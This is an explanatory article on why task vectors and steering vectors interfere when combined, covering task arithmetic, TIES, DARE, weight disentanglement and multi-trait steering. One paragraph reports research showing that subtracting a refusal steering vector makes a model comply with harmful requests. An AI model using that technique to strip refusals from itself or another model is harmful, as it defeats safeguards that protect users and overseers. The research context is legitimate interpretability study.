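# Interference in model merging and in activation steering: do the diagnoses and fixes carry over?

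## What are task vectors and steering vectors?

Model merging and activation steering both change the behaviour of a neural network, such as a large language model, after its main training. Model merging combines the weights of several specialised copies of one model into a single set, usually without further training. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it processes text. Both methods represent a skill or behaviour as a vector, and people who want several behaviours at once add the vectors together. A behaviour often works less well when its vector is combined with others, and researchers call this loss interference.

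### Weights, fine-tuning and task vectors

A network's weights are numbers it learns during training, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. A large language model has billions of them, mostly in large matrices. Developers first train a base model on a broad body of text or images. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for one task or behaviour, which shifts the weights slightly.

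Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight, so each specialised copy is as large as the original. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a matrix to add to it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their product is the same size as $W_0$ but is determined by far fewer parameters. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

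A task vector records what fine-tuning changed. Write all the base model's weights as one long list $\theta_0$ and the weights after fine-tuning on task $k$ as $\theta_k$. The task vector is the difference, entry by entry:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0$$

A task vector has one entry for every weight in the model. A LoRA update also gives a task vector, which contains the product $BA$ for each adapted matrix and zeros everywhere else (*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

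Task arithmetic edits the base model by adding scaled task vectors to it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_k s_k \tau_k$$

The number $s_k$ is the scaling coefficient. With a single task vector and $s = 1$, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. With two task vectors and $s = 0.5$ for each, it returns the average of the two fine-tuned models. A negative coefficient subtracts a behaviour instead of adding it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) borrows the term "task vector" for a different object, the activation vectors that a model computes from worked examples in its prompt.

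### The first addition experiments

The method and its name come from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Their main tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP can classify pictures from the names of the classes, so it needs no new layers for each task, and the fine-tuned models keep the same list of weights, which subtraction requires. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image-classification datasets, including car models, textures, satellite photographs, traffic signs and handwritten digits. Because the datasets differ in difficulty, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each dataset by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that dataset alone. A score of 100% means that merging lost no accuracy.

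Adding the task vectors for each pair of the eight tasks gave one model per pair, and these models averaged 98.9%. Adding all eight gave 91.2% at best, while a single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%. Joint training is clearly more accurate, but it needs all the data in one place and a new training run for each added task, whereas adding task vectors needs only the finished models and a few seconds of arithmetic.

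Ilharco and colleagues scaled the whole sum by a single coefficient, which they chose using held-out data. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 came close to the best result in many cases. The merged model therefore usually contains less than half of each fine-tuning change, which affects how one counts the losses.

The language experiments are a harder test because other people had fine-tuned the models. The team downloaded six versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, question answering, summarisation and similar tasks, and added their task vectors in pairs. The average was 96.7%, with more spread than for images, and some pairs beat the specialised models. In another experiment, the team took T5 models fine-tuned on four tasks from the language-understanding benchmark GLUE and searched 427 public checkpoints for a task vector that would help when added. The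 average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. That is a small gain for the best of several hundred candidates, and it is weak evidence of how a typical task vector from someone else's model would perform.

Why did addition work at all? Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, and they guessed that this keeps the tasks out of one another's way. It is a plausible guess, but the plain sum gets steadily worse with more tasks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis, gives average accuracies for sums of 8, 14 and 20 task vectors on ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP:

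| Tasks in the sum | Base model | Sum of task vectors | Separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.3% | 70.8% | 92.8% |
| 14 | 57.2% | 65.3% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 60.5% | 91.4% |

The base model already gets about half of the answers right, so a fairer measure is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that survives. The sum keeps about half of that improvement with eight tasks, about a quarter with fourteen, and about an eighth with twenty. Dividing by the fine-tuned accuracy, as Ilharco and colleagues did, makes the twenty-task sum look much better, at 66.8%, but the base model would score 62.4% on the same measure.

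These figures look worse than the original 91.2%, probably in large part because of model size. In Crisostomi's results with fourteen tasks, the larger ViT-L/14 keeps 84.0% of the fine-tuned accuracy, while ViT-B/32 keeps 72.1%. Newer merging methods do far better on these tasks than the plain sum, which now serves mostly as a baseline.

### Activations and steering vectors

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers for a given input, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Because the layers work by addition, a person can easily add a vector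 of their own.

A steering vector is a fixed vector that somebody adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation before the change, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its scaling coefficient. The later layers use $h'$ in place of $h$. The steering vector has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 entries, while a task vector for the same model has about eight billion.

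The most common recipe for $v$ is a difference in means. Collect one set of inputs or responses that show the behaviour, $D_+$, and another that lacks it, $D_-$. Run both through the model, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

Suppose the activations had three entries. If the average with the behaviour is (3, 1, 1) and the average without it is (1, 2, 1), the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1, 0). The third entry is 0 because it is the same in both averages. Anything the two sets share, such as grammar or topic, should cancel in this way if the sets are well matched.

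In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built a steering vector for refusal. They computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at each layer and at several token positions after the request. They kept the vector that worked best, which for the small model Gemma 2 2B came from layer 15. Adding this vector pushes the model to refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it pushes the model to comply with harmful ones.

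An earlier method, Activation Addition, subtracted the activations of just two prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the one pair with hundreds, to average out the accidents of any particular wording. (For paired examples, the mean of the differences is the same as the difference of the means.)

To steer towards several behaviours at once, the simplest method is again a weighted sum:

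$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, write it this way for vectors that share a layer, and also consider putting each vector at its own layer. They describe the earlier evidence on adding steering vectors as mixed, saying that some teams reported destructive interference, others reported modest success, and nobody isolated the cause.

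### How to measure interference

The same measurement works for both kinds of vector. Apply one vector by itself, at a setting that suits it, and score the behaviour it is for. Then apply the whole combination and score the same behaviour again. The interference for behaviour $k$ is the drop:

$$I_k = \text{score}_k(\text{vector } k \text{ alone}) - \text{score}_k(\text{all vectors together})$$

A negative value means that the other vectors helped. The 98.9% figure for pairs of CLIP task vectors is the same kind of measurement, and corresponds to an average loss of about 1% of the fine-tuned accuracy.

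In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) measured the interference between steering vectors directly. They built difference-in-means vectors for 36 traits of writing style, such as formal tone, rhyme or heavy use of emojis, and tuned the layer and coefficient for each trait. They then applied the vectors two at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used another language model to score the strength of each trait from 0 to 100. Trait scores were about 16 to 40 points lower than with each vector alone, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors.

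Interference between the two vectors may account for only part of that drop. One of the methods averages the two scaled vectors, which halves the strength of each, so we would expect a weaker effect even if the vectors didn't interact. But this dilution cannot explain the whole drop, because scores still fell by 27 points in Qwen and 19 in Llama when Subbiah and colleagues put the vectors at different layers and kept each at its full tuned strength.

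Merging has the same complication, since a coefficient of 0.3 to 0.5 also dilutes every task vector. This dilution arguably still counts as part of the loss from combining, because people lower the coefficient when the full-strength sum works badly. However, researchers who want to find the cause of the loss should also test each vector alone at the reduced strength.

Measuring only the drop in the target behaviour can also miss damage to the model's other behaviour. Subbiah and colleagues therefore scored coherence, again out of 100, and treated anything under 75 as at least somewhat incoherent. In Qwen, the method that lost the most trait expression, 40 points, still produced text with a coherence of 97. Putting the vectors at different layers preserved more of the traits but lowered coherence to about 41, so it did not remove the interference.

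The figures of one per cent for merging and 16 to 40 points for steering suggest that steering vectors combine less well, but they are not directly comparable because the two studies use different models, tasks and measures. For example, a judge model's rating of how sarcastic an email sounds has no right answer or natural ceiling, unlike accuracy at naming traffic signs.

### Why compare the two

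Task vectors and steering vectors are used in similar formulas. Each formula multiplies a set of vectors by coefficients and adds them to a starting point, which is the model's weights for task vectors and its activations for steering vectors. In both cases, researchers hope to build each behaviour once, store it as a vector, and combine the vectors on demand without retraining. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) start from this parallel in *First-Order Steering*. They note that merging methods already combine behaviours with high accuracy, while steering several behaviours at once remains hard. They look for a way to turn weight changes into steering vectors so that steering can benefit from the work on merging.

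Merging researchers have traced part of the interference between task vectors to redundant entries, which are small values that a task vector does not need, and to sign conflicts, where two task vectors push the same weight in opposite directions. They have developed fixes for both. Steering vectors also have small entries and can also disagree in sign, so it is arithmetically possible to apply the same fixes to them.

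It is much less certain that the fixes would help. A weight matrix multiplies the activation that reaches it, so the effect of a task vector changes with the input, while a steering vector adds the same vector whatever the input. Each entry of a task vector also belongs to one connection in the network, and it is not obvious that a single entry of the residual stream has a comparable meaning. The diagnoses and fixes from model merging may depend on these properties of weights, or they may hold for sums of behaviour vectors in general and so carry over to steering.

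## What goes wrong when task vectors are added together?

Merged models usually lose accuracy, but researchers disagree about why, and they do not all mean the same thing by interference. Crisostomi notes that the field has no established formal definition. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) uses the term for the drift of the merged model's predictions away from those of the specialised models, whatever the cause. Others use it for a collision between individual entries of the task vectors. A fix for colliding entries can help with steering only if such collisions are part of the problem there.

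We can rule out mismatched neuron order as a cause. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so two networks trained from scratch tend to have their neurons in unrelated orders. Averaging them mixes neurons that do different jobs. But models fine-tuned from the same base model keep its neuron order, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains, so the same entry in two task vectors refers to the same connection between the same neurons.

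### Redundant entries and opposing signs

In the best-known diagnosis, *TIES-MERGING*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argue that merging shrinks the entries that matter in two ways. First, redundant entries dilute influential ones. If three task vectors have the values 0.9, 0.03 and 0 at one coordinate, the average is only 0.31, although the first task depends on its large value and the others hardly use theirs. Second, entries can have conflicting signs. If two vectors have the values 0.9 and −0.8, their average is 0.05, which suits neither task.

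Averaging causes the dilution, since a plain sum of the first three values would be 0.93. But the scaling coefficient usually applied to that sum shrinks the large value in much the same way.

Yadav and colleagues showed that task vectors contain redundant entries. They fine-tuned the language model T0-3B on eleven tasks using (IA)³, a method that learns vectors for rescaling activations and so falls somewhere between changing weights and steering. When they kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and set the rest to zero, average performance stayed about the same.

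Ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave similar redundancy. In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) removed the smallest entries from the task vectors of fully fine-tuned CLIP models. With eight tasks on ViT-B/32, the trimmed models kept 98.4% of their accuracy. A rough calculation from their reported storage sizes suggests that about 16% of the entries remained. Most entries are evidently unnecessary for their own task, but this does not show that they harm other tasks.

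Yadav and colleagues trimmed the eleven vectors to their top 20% of entries and counted the coordinates where the signs disagreed. Conflicts appeared with only two models and became more common as they added models, up to eleven. Some of this increase would occur even if the tasks were unrelated, because each added vector is another chance for a disagreement. If every entry were non-zero and had its sign set by a coin flip, two vectors would disagree at half of the coordinates, and ten vectors would have at least one disagreement at 99.8% of them.

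Two further experiments, both with the (IA)³ vectors, tested whether signs matter. In one, Yadav and colleagues randomly flipped the signs of some entries in each task vector separately. Flipping entries among the largest 20% or 30% severely reduced performance, which fell steadily as the probability of a flip rose. Flipping entries among the smallest 70% or 80% had little effect. This is good evidence that task performance depends on the large entries and that their signs are essential. However, the experiment involved no merging, and flipping an entry's sign changes it more than partial cancellation by another task does.

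The other experiment did involve merging. The TIES method chooses one sign for each coordinate by sign election and discards the values that disagree. Yadav and colleagues replaced the elected signs with those of a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sum of task vectors | 63.9 |
| TIES with elected signs | 66.4 |
| Separate fine-tuned models | 71.4 |
| TIES with the joint model's signs | 72.0 |
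| Joint training | 73.1 |

Using the signs from a model trained jointly on all the tasks closed more than four-fifths of the gap between TIES and joint training. But signs alone contain a lot of information. If two long vectors have normally distributed entries with the same signs but unrelated magnitudes, their cosine similarity is about 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Keeping only the values that agree with the joint model's signs therefore pulls the merged vector strongly towards the joint solution. The gain was much smaller, with a best score of 67.7, when Yadav and colleagues estimated the signs by joint training on only 32 examples per task. The experiment shows that good signs are nearly enough for a good merge, but not that sign conflicts cause most of the loss.

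### Models of the same task conflict too

Yadav and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on the same task conflicted in sign about as often as models fine-tuned on different tasks, which complicates their diagnosis. They tested this on three tasks from GLUE, downloading ten versions of the language model BERT that other people had fine-tuned on each task. They suspect that many sets of weights in a large network could do the same job, so separate training runs can push one weight in opposite directions and still produce equally good models.

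If that is right, a sign conflict is poor evidence that two tasks require different changes to a weight. It may only mean that two training runs took different routes. The conflicts could still do damage, since +0.9 and −0.8 nearly cancel whatever the cause. But merging the ten same-task models worked quite well despite frequent sign conflicts. The sum of their task vectors, suitably scaled, scored 71.8 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 70.8 for running all ten models and combining their predictions. TIES, which resolves the conflicts, scored 72.2, only 0.4 points above the plain sum. On the other two tasks, the difference between TIES and the plain sum was also under one point, and on one of them TIES was slightly worse.

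The number of sign conflicts is therefore not a reliable measure of interference. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, had fewer sign conflicts with one another than models trained on example answers. The difference was clearest among the largest task-vector entries. Having fewer conflicts may help explain why models trained by reinforcement learning merge well, but the count alone cannot establish this.

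Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on eight GLUE tasks, merged all 28 pairs of the resulting models with five methods, and checked which measures of conflict correlated with the loss. The table gives the range of p-values across the five methods. By convention, a p-value under 0.05 is statistically significant.

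| Measure for a pair of models | p-values |
|---|---|
| Share of entries with opposite signs | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Size of the conflicting changes | 0.16 to 0.98 |
| Cosine similarity of the task vectors | 0.26 to 0.64 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.001 to 0.145 |

Cao and colleagues ran both specialised models on the same inputs and compared their hidden states, here the activations of the last layer. This measure was significant for every merging method except DARE, whose results were generally unstable. The cosine result also counts against the guess by Ilharco and colleagues that near-perpendicular task vectors keep tasks apart, at least as a way to predict which pairs will merge well.

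The test is limited because a p-value above 0.05 does not show that a correlation is absent, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, and because the 28 pairs come from only eight models and so are not independent. One task may also account for much of the result. WNLI, a small pronoun-resolution task, had by far the least similar hidden states, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 38.0% in an eight-way average, while accuracy on the sentiment task SST-2 fell by less than two points. Still, if sign conflicts were the main cause of the loss, we'd expect to see some evidence of that in these pairs.

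Cao and colleagues support the hidden-state measure with a geometric argument. If two specialised models produce hidden states a distance $\Delta$ apart on the same inputs, no merged model's hidden states can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both. This is true, but a merged model only has to behave like the traffic-sign model on traffic signs and like the digit model on digits, not like both on the same inputs.

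### Interference between tasks that share no weights

Wang and colleagues separated two explanations that the sign-conflict account treats as one. Merging might erase what each task vector contained by diluting or cancelling its entries, which they call information erasure. Or the information might survive in the merged vector, but the changes made for other tasks might prevent the model from using it properly, which they call task interference.

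They tested the difference by making erasure impossible. They randomly divided the model's weights into eight equal, non-overlapping sets, one for each of the eight image tasks from the original CLIP experiments. For each task, they fine-tuned only the weights in its set. At most one task vector then had a non-zero entry at any coordinate, so entries could not average out or conflict in sign.

| Fine-tuning | Separate models | Merged model | Share of accuracy kept |
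|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 92.8% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| Non-overlapping sets | 89.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

The merged models lost almost exactly the same share of their accuracy. This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against colliding entries as the main cause, because the experiment removed the collisions instead of only measuring what they correlate with. However, restricting each task to a random eighth of the weights may have required larger changes to those weights, and so replaced one kind of interference with another.

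Wang and colleagues then returned to ordinary fine-tuning and looked for each task's information in the merged vector. For task $t$ they kept an entry of the sum $\tau_{\text{sum}}$ only where

$$|\tau_t| \geq \lambda_t\,|\tau_{\text{sum}} - \tau_t|$$

and set the rest to zero. With $\lambda_t = 1$, this keeps an entry when the task's own change is at least as large as the combined change from all the other tasks. In the twenty-task test on ViT-B/32, where the plain sum does so badly, choosing a mask for each task brought the average to 90.6%, within a point of the separate models.

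The masks support the diagnosis less strongly than the controlled experiment does, because building a mask requires the original task vector, and the mask stores one bit about the task for every weight. But a cruder mask that used the same storage and selected the largest entries reached only 75.3%, so the extra bits alone don't explain the recovery. The masks also show how unevenly tasks use the merged vector. Some entries belonged to only one task's mask. Wang and colleagues call these selfish, because they help that task and may disturb all the others. They call entries in no task's mask catastrophic, because these can only do harm.

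How can tasks interfere if they change different weights? Every input passes through all the weights, including those that changed for some other task. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. Fine-tuning for task A changes the first weight by $a$, and fine-tuning for task B changes the second by $b$. For an input of 1, the merged network's output is

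$$(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$$

On an input from task A, the output should be $1 + a$, so the error is $b + ab$. The term $b$ is task B's change acting where it isn't wanted, which we can call spillover. The term $ab$ is a cross-term that exists only when both changes are present.

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured the cross-term in language models. The experiments ran the same prompt through the base model, a model with task vector A, a model with task vector B, and a model with both. At each layer the cross-term is

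$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

where each $h$ is the activation in one of the four models. Zhu then chose settings where merging had badly damaged the model, and subtracted the whole cross-term from the merged model's activations while it ran. If the interaction between the task vectors were the cause, this should have repaired the model. It repaired nothing, at either of two model sizes. Zhu concludes that the damage comes from the displacement each task vector produces by itself, which in the small example is $b$ and not $ab$.

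In Zhu's collapsed merges, the method that best preserved behaviour had the largest measured cross-term, so a developer who used the cross-term to measure interference would have picked the wrong model. Measures of how far the hidden states had moved did rank the methods correctly, which fits with what Cao and colleagues found.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a formal condition for task vectors to combine without interference. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $D_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$. The sets must not overlap. The model is weight disentangled for these tasks if

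$$f\Big(x;\, \theta_0 + \sum_k s_k \tau_k\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_0 + s_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in D_t \\ f(x;\, \theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

The condition requires each task vector to change the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. The vectors may overlap and conflict in sign to any extent, provided that their effects stay separate. A model could satisfy this condition perfectly and still be bad at every task.

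Real models satisfy it only roughly, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure the disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

$$\xi(s_1, s_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_t}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0 + s_t\tau_t),\; f(x;\theta_0 + s_1\tau_1 + s_2\tau_2)\big)\Big]$$

For classification, the distance is 1 when the two models predict different classes and 0 when they agree. The error is therefore the share of task 1's inputs whose prediction changes when we add $\tau_2$, plus the share of task 2's inputs whose prediction changes when we add $\tau_1$. It captures both spillover and cross-terms. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the error was small near the base model and grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. This helps explain why the best coefficient is usually below 1. A smaller coefficient weakens the effect of each task vector, but it keeps the model in the region where the error is small.

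An earlier hypothesis was that addition works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs change in proportion to the weight change. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by replacing CLIP with its first-order approximation around the base model, which keeps only the proportional part of each output change. With the original task vectors, merged accuracy on eight tasks fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the rest of the output change clearly matters. But when they fine-tuned the approximated model directly, merged accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The merged model also kept more of the separate models' accuracy, 85.4% compared with 76.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

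In a first-order model, the effects of task vectors add exactly, so the output has no cross-terms. Merging still lost almost 15% of the accuracy. That loss must come from spillover, or from the lower coefficient that people choose to limit spillover. This agrees with Zhu's result, though the method is quite different.

Disentanglement also depends on pre-training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, and the separate models averaged 48.5% accuracy. Adding their task vectors produced a model with 5.5% accuracy, about the same as the randomly initialized model.

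### What produces disentanglement?

The formal condition describes a successful merge more than it explains why the merge works. It is still unclear which features of pre-training produce this condition, and *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) lists the training data and the training algorithm among the factors not yet understood.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose a cause inside the model. Using the first-order approximation, they show that task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone when

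$$\tau_j \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_t$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the direction in which a change of weights most affects the output for $x$. The condition requires task $j$'s vector to be perpendicular to this direction for task $t$'s inputs. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on separate features within a layer, a property they call task-feature specialisation. They also prove that a model with this property would have perpendicular groups of columns in its weight matrices, and they find that the angles between columns in CLIP ViT-B/16 cluster around 90°. This is weak evidence of specialisation, since random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular too.

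The OrthoReg paper acknowledges that real tasks often share features, so the ideal case rarely holds. Its method adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight change to be perpendicular to one another. For ViT-B/32, this raised the merged model's accuracy on eight tasks from 70.3% to 73.4%, and the share of the separate models' accuracy that it retained from 77.6% to 93.9%. For ViT-L/14, that share reached 100%, which the paper describes as a near-total absence of interference.

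The difference between those two gains suggests that OrthoReg removes much of the interference but also makes the separate models considerably worse. If a merged accuracy of 73.4% is 93.9% of what the separate models achieve, they must average about 78%, compared with about 91% without OrthoReg. The merged model is still more accurate with OrthoReg, by about three points on ViT-B/32 and four on ViT-L/14, and these absolute gains are the fairer numbers to quote.

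### Overlap can help as well as harm

Liu, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *GLOBA* that overlap between tasks can be useful as well as risky. They treated each layer's weight change as a matrix that maps certain directions in the incoming activations to certain output directions. They split one model's task vector into parts that shared neither input nor output directions with the other model's task vector, and parts that overlapped with it in various ways.

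Adding the fully separate parts changed the first model's score by at most 2.2%, and usually by 1% or less. Adding the overlapping parts sometimes raised scores a lot and sometimes lowered them a lot. When a Llama 2 7B model for instructions was merged with one for code, every kind of overlap improved the code score, and together the overlaps raised it by 72%. The merged model solved 31.6% of the programming problems, compared with 20.8% for the code model alone.

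Merging a mathematics model with the code model gave very different results. Adding only the overlapping parts with opposite signs reduced the mathematics score from 51.6% to zero, but adding only the parts with the same sign also reduced it, to 5.4%, so the first result is weak support for the sign-conflict diagnosis. (These are signs along the shared directions that the method computes, not the signs of individual weights.) When Liu, Li and Zhou added all the parts together, the mathematics score was 43.1%. The harms from the separate parts therefore don't sum to the harm from adding them all, which suggests that cutting out part of a task vector can itself do harm.

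Adding task vectors can therefore still cause problems where their signs agree, and the parts with opposite signs can be worth keeping. In a merge of the mathematics and instruction models, amplifying the opposite-sign parts by a factor of 1.2, rather than removing them, gave the best overall balance.

### How to tell the diagnoses apart

All these diagnoses predict that losses grow as people add more tasks, so the decline from eight to twenty task vectors does not distinguish between them. Researchers can tell them apart by merging vectors that share no entries, or by adding only one task's vector to the base model and measuring how the model's accuracy on a different task changes.

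| Suspected cause | Vectors that share no entries | One vector, tested on another task |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant entries | Little or no loss | No damage |
| Sign conflicts | Little or no loss | No damage |
| Cross-terms | Loss remains | No damage |
| Spillover | Loss remains | Damage |

Wang and colleagues ran the first test, and the loss remained. Zhu's experiment and the loss in first-order models both support spillover more than cross-terms. If the hidden-state account is right, the same pairs of tasks should fail to merge whatever the method, because the specialised models process the same inputs too differently.

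The causes can also occur together. Trimming and sign election might reduce spillover even if sign conflicts are not the main problem, because they remove a large part of every task vector and leave less of it to act on other tasks' inputs. An improvement from TIES is therefore compatible with several of these diagnoses. Sign election would have to beat a control that removes the same number of entries, with the same total magnitude but chosen regardless of sign, to support the sign-conflict account in particular.

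## How do the merging fixes work?

Most fixes for interference need no further training. They edit the task vectors before adding them or edit the sum afterwards, and each is based on a diagnosis of what goes wrong. TIES and DARE are meant to stop individual entries from diluting or cancelling one another. Consensus merging removes entries that help too few tasks. A newer group of methods works on directions within each weight matrix, and these have the best scores on the standard image tasks. The scores below come mainly from the papers that introduced the methods, mostly on models that are now old, so they are best treated as historical results. Some of the methods fail in later tests on newer models, which are described after these scores.

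### TIES

TIES answers the diagnosis of redundant entries and sign conflicts. Yadav and colleagues define it in four steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the entries with the largest magnitudes, typically the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect signs.** At each coordinate, add up the remaining values. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. **Take the disjoint mean.** At each coordinate, average only the non-zero values that have the elected sign.
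4. **Scale.** Multiply the result by a scaling coefficient and add it to the base model's weights.

If $\hat\tau_{k,i}$ is entry $i$ of task $k$'s trimmed vector, the elected sign and the merged entry are

$$\gamma_i = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_k \hat\tau_{k,i}\Big), \qquad \tau_{\text{merged},i} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{k \in A_i}\hat\tau_{k,i}$$

where $A_i$ is the set of tasks whose value at $i$ has the sign $\gamma_i$.

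Here is a small example with three tasks and four weights, keeping the top two entries of each vector:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Task 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| Task 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 0.02 |
| Plain mean | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TIES | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |

Trimming leaves (0.9, 0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.7, −0.9, 0). Only task 1 still has a value at the first weight, so TIES keeps the full 0.9. At the second weight it averages 0.8 and 0.7. At the third, the positive values total 1.1, which is larger in magnitude than −0.9, so TIES drops the −0.9 and averages 0.5 and 0.6.

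This merge serves task 3 poorly, because TIES discards that task's largest change, −0.9, and moves the weight by 0.55 in the opposite direction. The plain mean would have left the weight close to its base-model value, which might have been better for task 3.

The TIES vector is also about two and a half times as long as the plain mean. A larger scaling coefficient would lengthen the plain mean just as well, so a fair comparison has to tune the coefficient for both. Yadav and colleagues did this with held-out data, for seven language tasks on T5 and eight image tasks on CLIP:

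| Model | Sum of task vectors | TIES | Separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 73.2 | 73.9 | 82.8 |
| T5-large | 73.3 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 70.1 | 73.6 | 90.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 94.2 |

TIES beat the plain sum every time, but it closed only 7% to 23% of the gap between the sum and the separate models. The gain on T5-large may depend on the exact model. When Wang and colleagues merged the same seven tasks on a variant of T5-large, TIES scored 69.6, below the plain sum's 71.9.

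Yadav and colleagues also tested fixed settings for people who have no held-out data. TIES kept the top 20% of entries and used a coefficient of 1, while the sum used a coefficient of 0.4. On ViT-B/32, TIES scored 72.4 and the sum scored 60.4. Tuning only the sum's coefficient raised its score to 70.1, so most of the 12-point gap came from a bad coefficient. On T5-base, TIES scored 69.7 and the sum scored 73.2.

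They then removed one step at a time, using T5-base and the (IA)³ vectors for eleven language tasks. The table also shows how each change would affect the small example.

| Version | Small example | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | (0.9, 0.75, 0.55, 0) | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | (0.5, 0.75, 0.55, 0.035) | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | (0.9, 0.75, 0.07, 0) | 73.1 | 69.6 |
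| Trimmed zeros count in the mean | (0.3, 0.5, 0.55, 0) | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Coefficient fixed at 1 | (0.9, 0.75, 0.55, 0) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Every step helped, but sign election added only 1.1 to 1.4 points. The two steps that helped most, scaling and leaving zeros out of the mean, both control how large the merged entries are. This gives more support to the idea that dilution does harm than to the idea that sign conflicts are the main problem.

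### DARE

TIES removes the small entries of a task vector on the assumption that the task needs them least. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that most entries can often be removed at random with little effect on the task. Their method, DARE ("drop and rescale"), sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, about a tenth of the entries remain, each ten times as large.

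The rescaling keeps the expected value of every entry the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_i] = p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\tau_i}{1-p} = \tau_i$$

A linear layer's output is a sum of its inputs multiplied by the weights, so its expected value doesn't change either. Any single draw will put the output somewhat off, but the errors from thousands of entries largely cancel. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the task vector of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, and rescaled the rest, the activations at every layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models tolerated more dropping. The 70-billion-parameter version still worked with 99% of the entries gone, while the 7B and 13B versions failed.

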